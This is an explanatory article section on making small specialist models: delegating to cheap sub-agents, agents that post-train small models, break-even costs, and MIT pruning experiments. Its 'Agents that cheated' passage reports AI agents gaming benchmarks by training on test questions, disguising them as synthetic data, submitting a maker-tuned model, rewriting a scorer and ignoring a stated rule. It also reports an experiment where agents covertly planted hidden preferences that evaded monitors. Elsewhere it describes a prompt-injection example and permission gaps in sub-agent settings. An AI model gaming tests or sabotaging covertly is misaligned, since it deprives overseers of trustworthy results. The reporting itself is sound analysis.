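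### Giving the legwork to a smaller model

Dividing the work saves more money if some of the sub-agents are much cheaper than the lead model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should be. Its authors are researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, though they state that the views are their own. The paper defines a small model as one that runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly one with fewer than 10 billion weights.

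They argue that agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or filling in a request to another program in a strict format, which leaves most of a large model's abilities unused. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. To replace the large model, a company would log the calls its agent makes, remove private information, group similar requests, and fine-tune a small model on each group. They suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb.

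Belcak and colleagues concede that large providers have economies of scale, though they say the matter is unsettled. A provider can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers, while one company's specialised payroll model may sit idle most of the month. Their evidence that small models are good enough comes largely from standard tests, and two of the seven model families they cite are NVIDIA's own. Doing well on a test of following instructions doesn't show that a model can do a useful share of a real job.

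Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested a more modest version of the idea, in which a large model leads and a small one handles the delegated tasks. They placed a relay between Claude Code and the models. It sends the lead model's calls to OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and the sub-agents' calls to a small model on a local machine. They used two small models, neither of which they trained. One, from the Qwen family, has 27 billion weights and needs a workstation graphics chip, so it is small only compared with the lead model. The other, MiniCPM5-2B, has 2 billion and fits on a laptop.

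The saving arises partly because an agent processes its whole context again at each step. If every step adds k tokens, an agent reads k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. With 2,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps come to 10.1 million tokens, but 50 steps come to about 2.6 million. Providers give a large discount on text that repeats from the previous step, and Gu and Lin included this discount in all their figures. Even so, delegating saves money whenever a sub-agent reads twenty files and sends a paragraph back to the lead model.

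On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 without a small helper, at an average cost of $2.11. With the 27-billion-parameter helper it again solved 29, and the average cost fell by 67% to $0.70. With the 2-billion-parameter helper it solved 30, and the cost fell by 66%. It answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without the 27-billion-parameter helper, which cut the cost by 59%. Neither helper could have replaced it, since on a sample of 30 programming tasks the larger helper solved 5 alone and the smaller one solved none.

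Gu and Lin also gave the lead model a short instruction about delegation. It tells the model to hand over investigation and testing but to write the code changes itself, to ask for reports of at most 150 words, and to check any reported fact before a fix depends on it. They then ran the programming tasks with and without the instruction:

| Model running the sub-agents | Instruction | Tasks solved, of 50 | Charge for GPT-6.1-Sol |
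|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| 27-billion helper | No | 28 | 55% |
| 2-billion helper | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27-billion helper | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2-billion helper | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone cut the cost by 40 points, and switching the sub-agents to the 27-billion helper cut it by another 27, so Gu and Lin credit the instruction with about three fifths of the saving. But the split depends on the order of the changes. Adding the helper first saves 45 points, and the instruction then saves only another 22. Both changes are clearly worth making, and the instruction is the easier one because it doesn't require a small model. It matters most with the 2-billion helper, where the lead model solved only 22 tasks without the instruction.

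Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss of quality. Renting the 27-billion-parameter helper would add only about ten cents to the cost of a long programming task, but delegation also raised the median time for long tasks from 25 to 38 minutes. The savings were smaller on short jobs, and 11% of the shortest ones cost more with delegation. The savings also depend on the lead model. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and needs only 18 turns for a task that takes GPT-6.1-Sol 84, so it has less work to delegate. Its cost fell only to 69% of the cost without delegation.

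Results are worse when the small model writes the code. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 delegate the writing to models with about 30 billion weights and then review their code. In one study, Opus working directly passed all 15 trials, while two ways of delegating passed 12 and 14. In a harder comparison, Opus passed all 45 trials, delegation to a Nemotron model passed 12, and a Qwen model given the same tasks passed none. Working directly also cost less per success, because delegating still meant paying for Opus to read and reject bad code.

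Jain's strict format rules caused part of that failure. The system rejected 36 pieces of code only because the helper had renamed some parameters, and 19 of them passed the hidden tests when Jain ran them later. Even with those included, the small models would be well behind. For a small helper, the choice of subtask seems to matter more than the number of weights. Delegent's 2-billion-weight model was useful for finding and checking things, while Jain's much larger ones were poor substitutes for the programmer.

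### A small model trained for one recurring job

The helpers in these two experiments weren't trained for the job, but in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained theirs to pick the right tools for a request from a catalogue too large to fit in a model's context. To book a flight and a hotel, for example, the model has to split the request in two, search the catalogue for each part, and choose one tool from each list of results.

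The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, had Llama-4-Maverick, a model with 402 billion weights, write worked examples. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward good plans and correct choices. A request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. The success rate of the model with 8 billion weights rose from 20.5% to 41.5%, and the one with 1.7 billion reached 37.6%. Maverick reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

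The trained models also did better than Maverick on three of four other sets of tools that they hadn't seen in training. On the fourth, TaskBench, Maverick scored 80.6% and the best small models 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that planning on TaskBench requires some knowledge of the subject. That would make it harder to keep a specialist narrow, because choosing a tool for a medical task may require knowing some medicine. Maverick dates from April 2025, so these results don't show that a small specialist would beat a leading model of late 2026.

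This is a specialist in a stronger sense than a Claude Code sub-agent because training changed its weights. Like other fine-tuning, that training wasn't designed to remove unrelated knowledge. People ran it, but AI agents can now train small helpers too.

### What limited permissions protect against

Limiting a sub-agent's tools helps prevent accidents. Anthropic gives the example of a documentation reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for changing them, so it can't overwrite one by mistake. Limits also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. If a comment in the payroll code contains an instruction to send the salary file to an outside address, a sub-agent with no internet access can't send it.

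The protection depends on which tools are on the list. A sub-agent without Claude Code's file-editing tools can still change a file if it can run commands on the computer. For a sub-agent that should only read a database, Anthropic suggests a script that checks each command and blocks any containing words such as INSERT and DELETE. The sample script doesn't check for REPLACE, which also writes data in some databases.

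Small errors in the settings can remove the limits too. Claude Code ignores a setting whose name it doesn't recognise, and a sub-agent with no list of tools inherits every tool available to sub-agents. Someone who misspells "tools" may therefore create a reviewer that can edit files. Turning on a sub-agent's memory also gives it tools for writing files. If the user has set the main conversation to skip permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, regardless of their own settings.

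A sub-agent's report can also cause harm. The sub-agent may read a malicious web page and repeat its instructions to the lead model, which often has wider permissions. Claude Code labels the report as a sub-agent's work, scans it for text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages, and flags any it finds. The scan doesn't determine whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic warns that it is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can access. It also wouldn't catch an ordinary false statement, such as a claim that all the payroll tests passed. The session's permission checks still apply to any action the lead model takes as a result, but they may allow it to edit the payroll code.

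Restricting a sub-agent's permissions also doesn't change the model's knowledge or tendencies, so even a sub-agent with no internet access could put the answer to a dangerous chemistry question in its report.

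## AI agents that train small specialist models

Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon trained the small models that beat Llama-4-Maverick at picking tools. An AI agent can now do that kind of work itself. It takes a small model that anyone can download and trains it for a single task, which includes finding the data, writing and running the training program, and fixing what breaks. This is the closest working version of a general model making its own specialist. The agent doesn't cut down a copy of itself, because a customer's Claude or GPT agent has no access to its own weights.

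### One chip and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents post-train language models. Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after the long first stage, in which it learns to predict text. A model that has completed only the first stage, called a base model, has learned a great deal but is bad at answering questions, and may respond to a question with more questions.

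Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one of seven target tests, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a chip that rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour. It received no starter code or training data. The tests covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program. A full round paired each of the four base models with each test, producing 28 specialists.

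Agents could run the target test while they worked to check their progress. They were not allowed to train on its questions, alter the scoring program or submit somebody else's model. A separate AI judge read the code from every run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

### A coding specialist, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions from a description.

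The agent began with a seven-item to-do list, checked the time and the chip, and ran the untrained model on 20 of the problems, none of which it solved. The agent then searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a training script that used LoRA. The script used more than 70 function names from the test to filter out exercises that resembled test questions.

The agent first tried to train the model on 203,178 examples, going through them twice. After 5 hours and 42 minutes, training was 38% complete with nine hours to go, and the command timed out. With just under four hours left to work, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and this run finished. The scoring program then couldn't load the result, because Gemma 3 also handles images and a settings file for them was missing. The agent downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7% on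 150 problems. The agent used the remaining time for one more round of training with 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and Claude cost $4.62. The agent debugged well but planned poorly, since an estimate from the first few minutes of training would have saved more than half the day. The result was well short of professional work, as the makers' own tuned versions of the four base models average 71.5% on this test. It was still a real gain over untrained Gemma-3-4B, which scored only 0.5% even with worked examples in its prompt.

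### Low averages and a few narrow wins

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, averaged 23.2% across all 28 specialists, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by their makers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark, notes that an agent's average reflects broad post-training skill, although each specialist has only one target.

In the average, each test has a weight proportional to 1 / (tuned score − untrained score), so a test counts more when the makers' own tuning gains fewer points on it. Competition mathematics counts three times as much as function calling.

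The same untrained models are harder to beat when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which raises their average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's specialists lead them by five points, entirely because of function calling, where the specialists averaged 75.9% and the untrained models with examples 1.7%. On the other six tests combined, with the same weighting, the specialists did slightly worse. For most of these tasks in early 2026, a company would have done about as well by adding examples to the prompt.

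On function calling, however, agents beat the developers' own tuned models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though Hugging Face had trained that version to use tools. Rank and colleagues count a third win, for Gemma-3-4B on graduate-level science, but the margin is very small, 33% to 31%, on a test where guessing scores 25%.

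The agents won on function calling because each could spend all ten of its hours on that one skill. Official post-training takes thousands of hours of chip time, but Google needed one model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. Function calling also suits this approach unusually well because public collections of examples exist, a program can check every answer, and this version of the test requires only a single call to a function whose description the model can read. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge, and a few hours of training can fix that. There is no such shortcut for creative writing, where no agent averaged more than about 10%, against 70% for the official models.

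The 89% was also an unusually good result. Over repeated runs and all four base models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling. Its scores varied enormously, and some runs lost their scores because the agent had trained the model on the test.

These results don't show which abilities the specialists lost. Rank and colleagues expect a model tuned for ten hours on function calling to be less general than before, but their benchmark measures only performance on the target task, so it can't show whether the function-calling Gemma got worse at chemistry, for example. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which extends the idea to models that handle more than text, also measures performance outside the target task.

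### How far the agents had come by late 2026

*TrainExplorer* (2026) collects newer results on the same seven tests and four base models, with the same weights, so they are comparable with the original ones:

| Who did the training | Average | Function calling | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 1.5% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| Nobody, but with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 31.5% | 5.1% |
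| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 64.0% | 7.5% |
| TrainExplorer, running on GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 92.0% | 59.0% | 11.4% |
| The models' makers | 51.1% | 85.0% | 71.5% | 29.2% |

Claude models have improved steadily. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and successive versions of Opus scored 17.1%, 23.2%, 28.6% and 32.9%. The specialists trained by GPT-5.6 Sol now beat the prompted base models on all seven tests, so the objection that a better prompt would do as well no longer holds. On function calling, they are also better on average than the official models.

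The agents' main weakness is now choosing what to try. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably complete the whole process and improve on the base model on every test. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school arithmetic from 10% to 65% within four hours, then kept adjusting the same recipe.

TrainExplorer is designed to break that habit. A planning agent first reads summaries of more than 300 papers on training and picks out methods that might suit the task. Then one agent proposes a change, a second carries it out, and a third compares the new model with the version it came from. Each round changes only one component, such as the data or the training method, so that the agents can tell what caused any difference. TrainExplorer switched its training objective or data source in 37.5% of successive runs, while Claude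 Code did so in 9.5%. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer's average score was 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code. In trials on the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

Giving agents the working habits of experienced engineers can also help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. One rule requires a small trial before any long training run, which would have saved most of the morning lost in the Opus 4.5 case. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%.

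Small differences between these systems' scores mean little, because the same model's score varies between studies. GPT-5.4 without any such help averaged 20.2% in the original study, 23.2% in Yu and colleagues' tests on a different chip, and 19.0% in TrainExplorer's table. That range is wider than TrainExplorer's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. TrainExplorer also keeps the version of a model that scored highest on the target test during the search, then runs it on the test three more times and reports the mean. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's output, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a version that happened to suit those questions. Other agents could also consult the test as they worked, so most of the trained models' scores are probably a little too high.

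FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, avoids this problem with a large hidden test that differs from the few samples the agent sees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the set-up in the newsletter *Import AI 481* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) covers it briefly. For each of the 21 tasks, the agent gets a 12-hour session on an ordinary computer and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 to buy data and time on training chips. It can fine-tune an existing model, train a new one, or do neither. On a task about generating screenshots, the best agent fine-tuned an image model with LoRA, but other agents scored well by having a language model write a program that draws the picture.

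A human researcher raised the average score by 56 points with $10 per task and by 66.1 with $200. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, raised it by 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 with $200, so with the larger budget it did slightly better than the person with $10. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, gained only four points from the extra $190, so the benefit of more computation evidently depends on how well the agent uses it.

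With much more compute, agents can also match professionals on a broad target. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four Claude Opus 5.5 agents work on one 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model for 104 hours, with eight chips each. The agents shared their notes and models, and received no research advice from people. They raised the model's score across six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the maker's tuned version from July 2025. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the maker's version scored 47.9. The agents couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher, but much of the public data they used came from stronger models.

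That project, which produced a small generalist, cost about $12,000 and used over 3,000 chip-hours, more than 300 times PostTrainBench's allowance. An agent can beat the official model at function calling for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two, so the cost of training a generalist is part of the case for specialists.

### Agents that cheated

When Rank and colleagues audited a later batch of agents, their AI judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material, by five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly into the training data. Others copied questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions but left the problems unchanged. A subtler method was to study which questions the model had failed and write training examples aimed at those. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted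 a version tuned by the model's maker instead of one it had trained. In an early version of the benchmark, an agent rewrote part of the scoring program.

Some of this may have been carelessness. The public function-calling data has a section labelled "train" that contains the test, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly failed to notice. In another run, the same agent noted that it must not use OpenAI's service to write training data, spent hours getting garbled results, and then used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. Whatever the cause, whoever receives the specialist gets a wrong score with it.

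Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, because Opus 4.6 performed best and was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. The evidence for a general pattern is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, and the judge can miss cheating or flag it wrongly.

The cheating shows that an agent's test score is poor evidence of how well its specialist works. If a company gives an agent 200 old payroll bugs and asks for a model that fixes them, the agent may return one that has memorised the 200 repairs. The company needs to test the model on bugs the agent has never seen, preferably on a machine the agent can't reach. Athanor's hidden tests worked this way. Their scores agreed with those on the visible tests, which is good evidence that the agents had improved the model and not just its scores.

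Hidden tests still depend on someone knowing the right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that their agents caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of training data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. A specialist model for payroll could therefore learn an outdated overtime rule and still pass the company's tests if they came from the same records as the training data.

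More worryingly, an agent might do its job well and also add something nobody asked for. Clark describes an experiment by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, in which agents had an ordinary training job and a secret second one, such as giving the new model a hidden preference. Every leading model in the experiment completed a substantial share of the secret jobs without spoiling the ordinary work. When agents were told only to stay covert, some of their sabotage looked no more suspicious to the monitors than honest runs did. The agents were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would sabotage a model without being told to. A company's hidden payroll tests would be unlikely to catch such an addition, since they only check payroll.

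### How many calls pay for a specialist

PostTrainBench gives a realistic figure for the training part of S, the one-off cost in the break-even formula S / (g − s). At $3 an hour, the chip for the Gemma coding run would have cost $28, and using Claude cost $4.62, for a total of about $33.

Suppose a company handles 10,000 messages a month from employees, such as "I worked until two on the 31st", and wants to turn them into commands for its payroll program. The general model costs one cent per message. The specialist costs a twentieth of that, which is within the range NVIDIA's researchers estimated for small models, so it saves 0.95 cents per message. The one-cent price and the message volume are illustrative.

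| What making the specialist involves | One-off cost | Messages to break even | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $33 | about 3,500 | 10 days |
| Three runs, of which one is usable | $99 | about 10,400 | 1 month |
| Three runs and $1,200 of checking by staff | $1,299 | about 137,000 | 14 months |

Training a small specialist model is now so cheap that checking it makes up most of the cost. A company could skip the checking and trust the agent's own test, but agents have a record of cheating, so this is a poor way to save money on anything that affects people's pay.

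Mistakes can also reduce or eliminate the saving. If the specialist fails on an extra fraction e of messages, and each failure costs c to fix, the saving per message falls to g − s − ec. With e at 5% and c at ten cents, the saving drops from 0.95 to 0.45 cents per message, and the break-even point roughly doubles to about 289,000 messages. If each failure costs twenty cents, the specialist loses an average of 0.05 cents per message, so it never breaks even.

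The price of a twentieth of a cent holds only if the chip running the specialist is kept busy. A company that rented an H100 around the clock for its payroll messages would pay $72 a day to handle about 330 messages, and the same money would buy 7,200 calls to the general model. The company would do better to share a chip with other customers or to run the specialist on a computer it already owns, since the model is small enough.

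### Generating an add-on from a description

Ten hours is a long time to wait for a specialist that may handle only one afternoon's work. In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a much faster method, Text-to-LoRA, which trains a separate network to produce LoRA add-ons. A user types a description of a task, such as "answer school arithmetic problems step by step", and the network produces the two thin grids B and A for each layer that LoRA adapts, in a single pass and without any examples of the task.

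Training the generator takes a large collection of tasks and a lot of computation, but each new add-on then takes almost no computation to make, so S is tiny even for a job that comes up a few dozen times. One copy of the underlying model can also serve many specialists, each with its own add-on. However, the generator works only from a sentence or two describing the task and what it learned from other tasks, and it doesn't test the result. A payroll add-on made this way could discuss overtime fluently but get the company's rules wrong. The generator can also make add-ons only for the model it was trained with.

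An add-on of this kind doesn't make the model smaller or reduce the computation needed per word, and it removes nothing, because LoRA leaves the original weights in place. Much the same is true of many specialists that agents train. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro retrained all the weights about two thirds of the time. Opus 4.5 merged its add-on into the Gemma weights at the end of the coding run, producing a single file with as many weights as before. Retraining all the weights or merging the add-on changes the stored weights, but the agent doesn't try to remove any knowledge in either case.

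## Pruning a general model for one task: the MIT experiments

The specialised models that AI agents train today keep much of the general knowledge in the models they came from. A developer who wants a model with only the knowledge needed for one task could train a new network on that task alone, or cut everything else out of an existing one. Michaud and colleagues at MIT tested both approaches in 2025. They started with very small networks, where they could control exactly what there was to learn, and then tried pruning on a small language model.

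### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

A model trained only on narrow data may not learn the simpler skills that a narrow skill builds on. Similarly, a child who can't subtract or multiply would make little progress with a book containing only long division.

To study this effect, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a row of zeros and ones, called bits. The first few are control bits, and each one selects some of the remaining bits, called task bits. The network has to output the parity of the selected task bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 if the number is even. It isn't told which task bits each control bit selects and has to learn this from examples with correct answers.

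Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and four task bits with values 1, 0, 1, 1. A selects the first and fourth task bits, and B selects the second and third.

| Control bits switched on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

A network that can already answer A and B separately can easily do the combined task. Each answer is 0 or 1, and the network only has to check whether exactly one of them is 1.

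The real experiment had 64 task bits and four control bits, each of which selected four task bits. With all four control bits on, the answer depended on 16 task bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Because the answer is a parity, a network that had found 15 of the 16 bits would still do no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy would not show that it was close.

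Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two layers of 128 neurons between input and output, on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, typically in under 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Because the combined task made up only a fifth of the mix, the 27 successful networks had seen far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

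One explanation is that the first layer works out the four simple answers and the second layer combines them. Networks with only one layer learned the combined task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give the network as many weights as the two-layer version didn't help; only 16 of 40 succeeded. But the second layer can't be the whole explanation, because one-layer networks trained on the mix still did better than two-layer networks trained on the combined task alone.

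Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without reading a large collection of text. Parity is also an extreme case because most real tasks give partial credit. A model that handles nearly all night shifts correctly makes fewer errors than one that handles half of them, so training can improve it gradually. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail completely on a skill that broader training teaches, but not how often this happens. Drexler's 2015 scheme partly allows for this problem, because each learner studies general material before its own subject.

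### Deciding which neurons a task needs

If a skill does require broad training, any narrowing has to come afterwards. The most direct way to find out whether a task needs a particular neuron is to delete the neuron and see how much worse the network does. Michaud and colleagues call the result an ablation score:

s_g = | E[ L(f(x; θ), y) − L(f(x; θ*_g), y) ] |

Here θ is all the network's weights, g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, and θ*_g is the same weights with that group set to zero. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output f is for an input x with the correct answer y, and E is the average over examples of the wanted task. If the average loss is 0.40 with the neuron and 0.43 without it, the neuron scores 0.03. The researchers delete neurons in order of score, lowest first.

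This method has two weaknesses. It scores neurons one at a time, so if two neurons do the same job, each may get a low score because the other can replace it, and the method may then remove both. The formula also ignores whether a change is good or bad, so a neuron that harms performance on the task gets a high score and stays.

Deleting every neuron in turn takes too long in a language model, which has a huge number of them. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the score from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Software can calculate all these slopes together. The estimate multiplies each slope by the distance from the weight to zero:

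ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θ_i) · (−θ_i) |, summed over the weights i in group g

For a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and slopes of 0.1 and 0.3, this gives 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.01. The estimate is accurate if the loss changes in a roughly straight line as the weights go to zero, but often it doesn't. When the researchers checked the estimate against real deletions in a language model, the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores was 0.80 for neurons. They also wanted to prune positions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but the estimate was almost useless for these, with a correlation of only 0.05.

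Another approach is to make the network easier to prune before deleting anything. The researchers continue training it on the wanted task, but add a penalty for having large neurons. This penalty is called the group lasso, and training minimises L + λR, where

R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ θ_i² ), with the inner sum over the weights i in group g

A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a size of √(9 + 16) = 5, which it adds to R, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Shrinking a neuron from 1 to 0 lowers R as much as shrinking it from 5 to 4, so the penalty pushes as hard on small neurons as on large ones, and many shrink to almost nothing. If the penalty used squares without the root, going from 5 to 4 would lower R by 9 and going from 1 to 0 would lower it by only 1, which would leave many small neurons in place.

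The penalty also encourages the model to unlearn other tasks. The extra training covers just the wanted task, so weights used only for other tasks do not reduce the loss, and the penalty gradually shrinks them toward zero.

### Parity skills that shared neurons

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on parity networks that had learned two families of tasks. One family used control bits A, B and C, separately and all together, and the other used D, E and F in the same way. The two families shared no task bits. The researchers wanted to keep the combined ABC task and remove the combined DEF task.

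Some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families, and accuracy on ABC fell quickly as the researchers deleted neurons. Another 1,000 steps of training on ABC restored the accuracy, even in more heavily pruned networks. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

Part of the DEF mechanism often survived the pruning too. The researchers pruned networks as far as they could while still being able to restore ABC to 98% accuracy, and in many of them a little training also brought back some of the ability to do DEF. The outcome depended heavily on a network's initial random weights, and in some networks the same procedure removed DEF cleanly.

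The group-lasso penalty worked much better. After 10,000 steps of training on ABC with the penalty, the researchers could prune the network further without harming ABC, and brief retraining didn't recover DEF at any level of pruning. This is the paper's best evidence that a general network can become a narrow one, although brief retraining is a weak test of whether a skill is permanently lost. The researchers also knew every task these networks had learned, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

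### Recognising only even digits

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits.

Michaud and colleagues compared four ways to make a small network that reached 97% accuracy on this task. They trained new networks from scratch, distilled new networks from the general one, pruned the general network using the penalty, and pruned it by estimated score before retraining it. For each method, they recorded how many neurons the final network had and how many training examples the method used.

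Both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to reach the target at a given network size. With fewer than 25 neurons, about 1% of the original 2,400, the other methods no longer reached 97% reliably, while aggressive pruning still could. Cutting the network quickly to its final size and then retraining it often worked best, despite a large drop in accuracy before retraining. The penalty was less convenient because its results depended heavily on λ and other settings.

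### Python and a small language model

For the language-model test, Michaud and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion weights. The narrow task was to predict the next token in Python programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. The loss on each token, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The original model's average loss of about 1.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 27%.

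Even light pruning by estimated score raised the loss sharply. Training with the group-lasso penalty made the model easier to prune, but it slightly worsened the model's predictions and took three days on an A100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers found it more efficient to skip this step, prune the model, and then repair the damage with ordinary training on Python code.

They therefore used that simpler method in the main comparison. They removed between 50% and 95% of the model's neurons and between 50% and 90% of the positions in its residual stream, then retrained what was left. They compared the pruned networks with new ones of various sizes, some trained from scratch on Python and others distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned networks reached a much lower loss than either. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly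 because they didn't tune the training settings for each network.

The choice of method matters for the safety case. In the parity networks, pruning followed by retraining often left the unwanted skill recoverable, whereas the penalty removed it. The language-model comparison still used pruning and retraining, because that method better preserved the wanted skill.

Pruning has a head start in such comparisons because somebody has already paid to train the general model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, measured how much of the advantage remains when that cost counts too. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of general text, removed half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They then trained new networks of the same reduced size, giving some only the last 50 billion tokens and others all 250 billion. The scores are averages over eight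 general tests:

| What the pruning removed | Pruned and retrained | New network, 50 billion tokens | New network, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With equal retraining data, the pruned models easily outperformed the new network. When the new network also got the data used to train the original, it beat the model that had lost entire layers but fell slightly short of the one that had lost individual weights. Deleting individual weights preserved the most ability but saved little or no computing time, because it leaves zeros scattered through grids that are as large as before, and ordinary chips process those no faster.

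Xu and colleagues also found that the advantage of pruning shrank as they removed more of the model, and had nearly vanished once they had removed 81% of it. They were making small general models, so it might be possible to cut more from a specialised model. If a company can download a good general model for free, pruning it still looks like the better starting point.

### Why random pruning caught up

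In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half of Llama's neurons and a fifth of its residual stream, choosing what to delete either by estimated score or at random. The randomly pruned model did worse at first. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

The researchers' explanation is that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their scores could find. If most neurons contribute a little to many skills, any half of them contains about as much of the Python skill as any other half. Other research on language models supports this view, finding that the features a model uses, such as a concept or a pattern in the text, are usually spread over many neurons, and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

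But the result also reflects how much retraining can repair. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned general models with up to 72 billion weights, then adjusted the remaining weights one section at a time so that each section's output matched the original's. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had lost half its weights, this took 1.4 hours and recovered much of the lost quality. After such repairs, sophisticated rules for choosing what to delete had less advantage over simple ones, especially in larger models. A skill could therefore start out in particular neurons and still survive random pruning, if the remaining neurons can take it over.

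The scores may also be part of the problem. For the residual stream, the estimated effects of deletions had almost no relation to the real effects, so "targeted" cuts there were probably not much better than random ones.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found clearer signs of specialised neurons. They used Qwen models that their maker had already specialised in mathematics or programming, and scored each neuron by comparing its activity on different kinds of text:

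S = (average activity on the target task − average activity on other tasks) / standard deviation

The other tasks were everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. A high-scoring maths neuron is much more active on maths problems than on these tasks. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring neurons, the models did better on their specialty than after random pruning. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% instead, performance on the specialty collapsed completely, while conversation and question answering remained fairly stable.

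This doesn't contradict the MIT result, because Siam and colleagues compared targeted and random pruning before any retraining. Their models were also specialised from the start, which may have made their skills more concentrated than those of a general model.

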